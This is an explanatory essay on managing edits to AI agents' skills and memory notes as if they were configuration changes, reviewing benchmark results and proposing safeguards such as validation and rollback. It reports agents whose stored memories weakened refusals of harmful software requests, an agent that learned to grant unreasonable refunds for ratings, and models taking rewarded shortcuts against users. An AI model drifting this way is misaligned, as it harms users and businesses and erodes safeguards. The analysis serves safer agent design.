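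Skills did much better in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills supplied by human contributors raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. One likely reason is that a skill can supply a specialist procedure the model doesn't know, whereas an instruction file often describes a project the agent can explore for itself. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering. The benchmark's builders rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so ordinary users will probably see smaller gains.

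Li and colleagues then had three agents write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skill, and a fresh session tried to solve the task with it.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

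All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, but bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skill. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up its time writing the skill and had none left to solve the task.

Some skills did contain serious errors. One stated that a 3D scan used millimeters and included a script to convert the units. Two later attempts ran the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. (The builders later changed that task's checker to accept millimeters too, so the task may have been ambiguous.)

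Self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026). The tasks and models have changed since then, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### How an agent erased its own notes

Some agents keep notes on what has worked and revise them as they go. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. The experiment used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all of its notes at every step.

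| | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In one rewrite, the model deleted over 99% of its notes, cutting them from roughly 14,000 words to about 90 (at about three-quarters of a word per token). Losing the notes should only have returned the agent to 63.7%, its score without them, so the remaining summary may have been worse than no notes, though a single case can't rule out chance.

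The case doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Dynamic Cheatsheet usually helped on AppWorld, where an agent using it averaged 51.9% across the benchmark's measures, compared with 42.4% for the same agent without notes.

Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping the notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After a task, the model identifies lessons and proposes a few new or changed items. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then merges these into the list and leaves the other items unchanged. A later step removes near-duplicates.

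The researchers ran their system with and without itemized edits. Accuracy was 63.7% without notes, 67.3% with notes rewritten in full, and 76.2% with notes edited one item at a time. Full rewriting helped a little in this test, but most of the gain came from itemized edits.

Itemized edits protect old advice from deletion, but they don't prevent bad additions. The shop's line "Ask only one question before acting" would become a new item in the list, next to the older instruction to offer a replacement.

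The quality of the notes also depends on how the agent learns whether it succeeded. On a test of labeling figures in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% without notes. Updating notes as it worked raised its score to 76.7% when it could see the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. When the researchers added harmful lessons at every fifth step, the model still scored 76.1%. Its score fell below 70.7% only when they added harmful lessons at every step.

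### Harm from memory and self-made tools

Notes that help an agent do its job can also make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful software. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without these strategies in memory and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model itself hadn't changed. The experiment used one agent with one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the effect might be smaller or larger in other agents.

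In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. The researchers measured this rate with only ten test requests, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

They also gave leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, the models took an action that had worked before but went against the interests of the user or the business. They never did this without the histories. The researchers wrote these histories to test for the problem, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

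Agents can also save tools they have written. In each of 25 tests, an agent first had a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The tool was unsafe in 34.5% of cases, and in the other 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. There is no comparison with agents that write new code each time, so these figures don't show how much of the risk comes from saving tools.

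### What newer experiments change

By late 2026, researchers were testing individual edits. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in a text-based household game. After the agent tried a task, a model rewrote the agent's skill based on that one attempt, and the researchers scored each version on separate tasks. Of 1,137 rewrites, 50% scored higher than the previous version, 42.2% scored lower and the rest tied. Chance probably explains many of the small changes, but 7.7% of rewrites lowered success by at least 10%.

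By comparison, Allamaraju found that about 5 in 10,000 changes at Expedia affected production. The two figures measure different kinds of harm, since a slightly lower score isn't an incident. Still, a company that released every rewrite untested would accept a much higher rate of bad changes than is usual for configuration changes.

| How the agent handled new versions of its skill | Average success |
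|---|---|
| No skill | 36.7% |
| Accepted every rewrite | 45.5% |
| Used a trained model to choose between old and new | 56.5% |

These results partly supersede the SkillsBench finding that self-written skills do harm. Even without checks, the agent did better with its own skills than with none, probably because it wrote them after trying a task and seeing the result, whereas the SkillsBench agents wrote theirs beforehand. But the agents in the table ran on small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the game has only six types of task. On one type, skills made the larger model worse even with the selector.

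The SkillsBench results come from stronger models, but newer models have since surpassed those too, and more capable models may write better skills. The newer skill experiments measure task success, not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether current models still become less cautious in the way Shao and colleagues found.

### How far the comparison with configuration holds

An edit to an instruction or skill, like an edit to a server setting, can take effect almost at once and can affect many agents if they share the file. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public and partner collections, so an author's edit could affect strangers' agents if those agents update their skills automatically.

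Instructions can also miss the checks that code receives. A team can require review for edits to AGENTS.md, but the project's tests run only its code. Skills that agents edit themselves may get even less scrutiny. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes methods that save a new skill if it passes structural checks, without testing whether it works better. The format check in the household game, for example, only confirmed that the skill had the right name, a description and four non-empty sections.

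The comparison is weaker in other respects:

- **Format.** Most instructions have no fixed format that a program could use to check their meaning. Some simple checks are still possible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues automatically tested rules that named a command or file, and a limit on how much text one edit may delete would have stopped the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122.
- **Consistency.** The same text can produce different behavior. In one of their examples, a new line required the agent to read a project index. Sixteen models each answered the same request five times, and only 43 of the 80 answers followed the line.
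- **Symptoms.** A bad instruction rarely crashes anything. The agent that misread the 3D scan finished its work normally and gave a wrong answer.
- **Authorship.** Programs already make many ordinary configuration changes, so automatic authorship isn't new. But an agent that edits its own notes may choose the lesson, follow it and judge whether it worked. If the rating rewards the wrong behavior, as it did with the refunds, each new success seems to confirm the mistake.
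- **Repair.** As with a timeout, restoring the old version doesn't undo actions already taken. An agent adds a further complication, because it may have written other notes while following the bad instruction, and those would survive.

### Which outage safeguards carry over

| Safeguard | For agent instructions |
|---|---|
| Validation | Needs altering: test behavior as well as format |
| Canary | Plausible for shared skills, but lacks evidence; impractical for constant edits |
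| Last known good version | Carries over if a test can identify the good version |
| Rollback | Carries over for files; needs better records and a way to repair completed actions |

The evidence is strongest for validation. The most direct method is to run the same tasks with the old and new instructions, but this can take far more work than the task that prompted the edit. Wang, Bai and colleagues did most of that work in advance by scoring many skills, then training a model to predict which of two texts would work better. It chose correctly for 95% of pairs it hadn't seen in training. Without that training, the same model did no better than accepting every rewrite.

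That result is a reason to be cautious about using an ordinary model as a reviewer. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejects edits that delete or contradict useful rules without good reason. This should help prevent collapse, but a model may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a sensible-looking new rule will work. A stronger model might do better than the small one in the household game.

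Validation also has to cover the software around the skill. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) discusses a system with a separate check that controls when an agent is offered each skill. Anyone who changes a skill's stopping conditions must also change the check and test that the two still match. A similar mismatch led to CrowdStrike's outage.

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites advice to release agent changes in stages, with a canary and conditions for rollback. No published trial appears to have measured how many bad skill edits this approach would catch.

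The method should suit a shared skill that changes once a week, but not notes that change after every task. If a bad edit lowered an agent's success rate from 55% to 45%, engineers would need about 390 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that rewrote its notes after every task would have replaced the new version hundreds of times by then. For such notes, as for Cloudflare's feature file, which is regenerated every five minutes, checking each version before use is probably more practical.

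Keeping a last known good version is easy for text. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), the agent keeps its current skill if a new one scores lower on a set of test tasks, and the system separately stores the version with the best score. This method would have preserved the long notes from step 60 if the tests had detected the drop in accuracy. But it depends on what the tests measure. If they had measured only the length of chats, the system would have stored the shop's bad skill as the best version.

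*SkillEvo* (2026) objects that a pass-or-fail test can reject an edit but can't find or repair the faulty part. Itemized notes make that part easier to find and repair, because engineers can remove one item at a time and test again, much as xAI and Anthropic did with lines in their prompts.

Rollback also needs a record of which version each agent used. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) found that the event records it examined for Claude Code and Codex identify a skill but not its revision. After a bad edit, the shop would therefore need another record, such as when each agent loaded the skill, to work out which customers to contact.

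Adding a corrective instruction is a poor substitute for reverting the change. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Removing the memories would restore the earlier setup, since the model hadn't changed, but it would also discard any useful lessons.

### The case for lighter control of private notes

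These checks may be excessive for notes that only one agent reads. Suppose the shop's 1,000 daily returns go to 100 agents, each with private notes. If one agent adds the bad line to its notes, about three customers a day get an unwanted refund, compared with 300 if all the agents share the line. A mistake of this size may cost less than testing every edit. Heavy controls could also stop agents from learning at all, and in the household game even unchecked edits did more good than harm on average.

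The argument is sound for low-risk work, but a note's blast radius depends on what the agents reading it are permitted to do, as well as how many read it. One agent with permission to delete a company's database can do more damage than 100 that only answer questions. Agents with private notes can also make the same mistake. If all 100 use the same model and receive the same ratings, many of them could independently learn that refunds please customers. Staged rollout wouldn't help because each agent would have written its own note, without a central release.

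Small errors are also harder to notice. If one in 20 affected customers complains, the single agent's mistake would produce about one complaint a week. The shop could reasonably let agents edit their private notes freely if it limited the refunds each agent could issue, kept old versions of the notes and compared refund rates across agents. It would need more thorough tests before copying one agent's notes into the shared skill.
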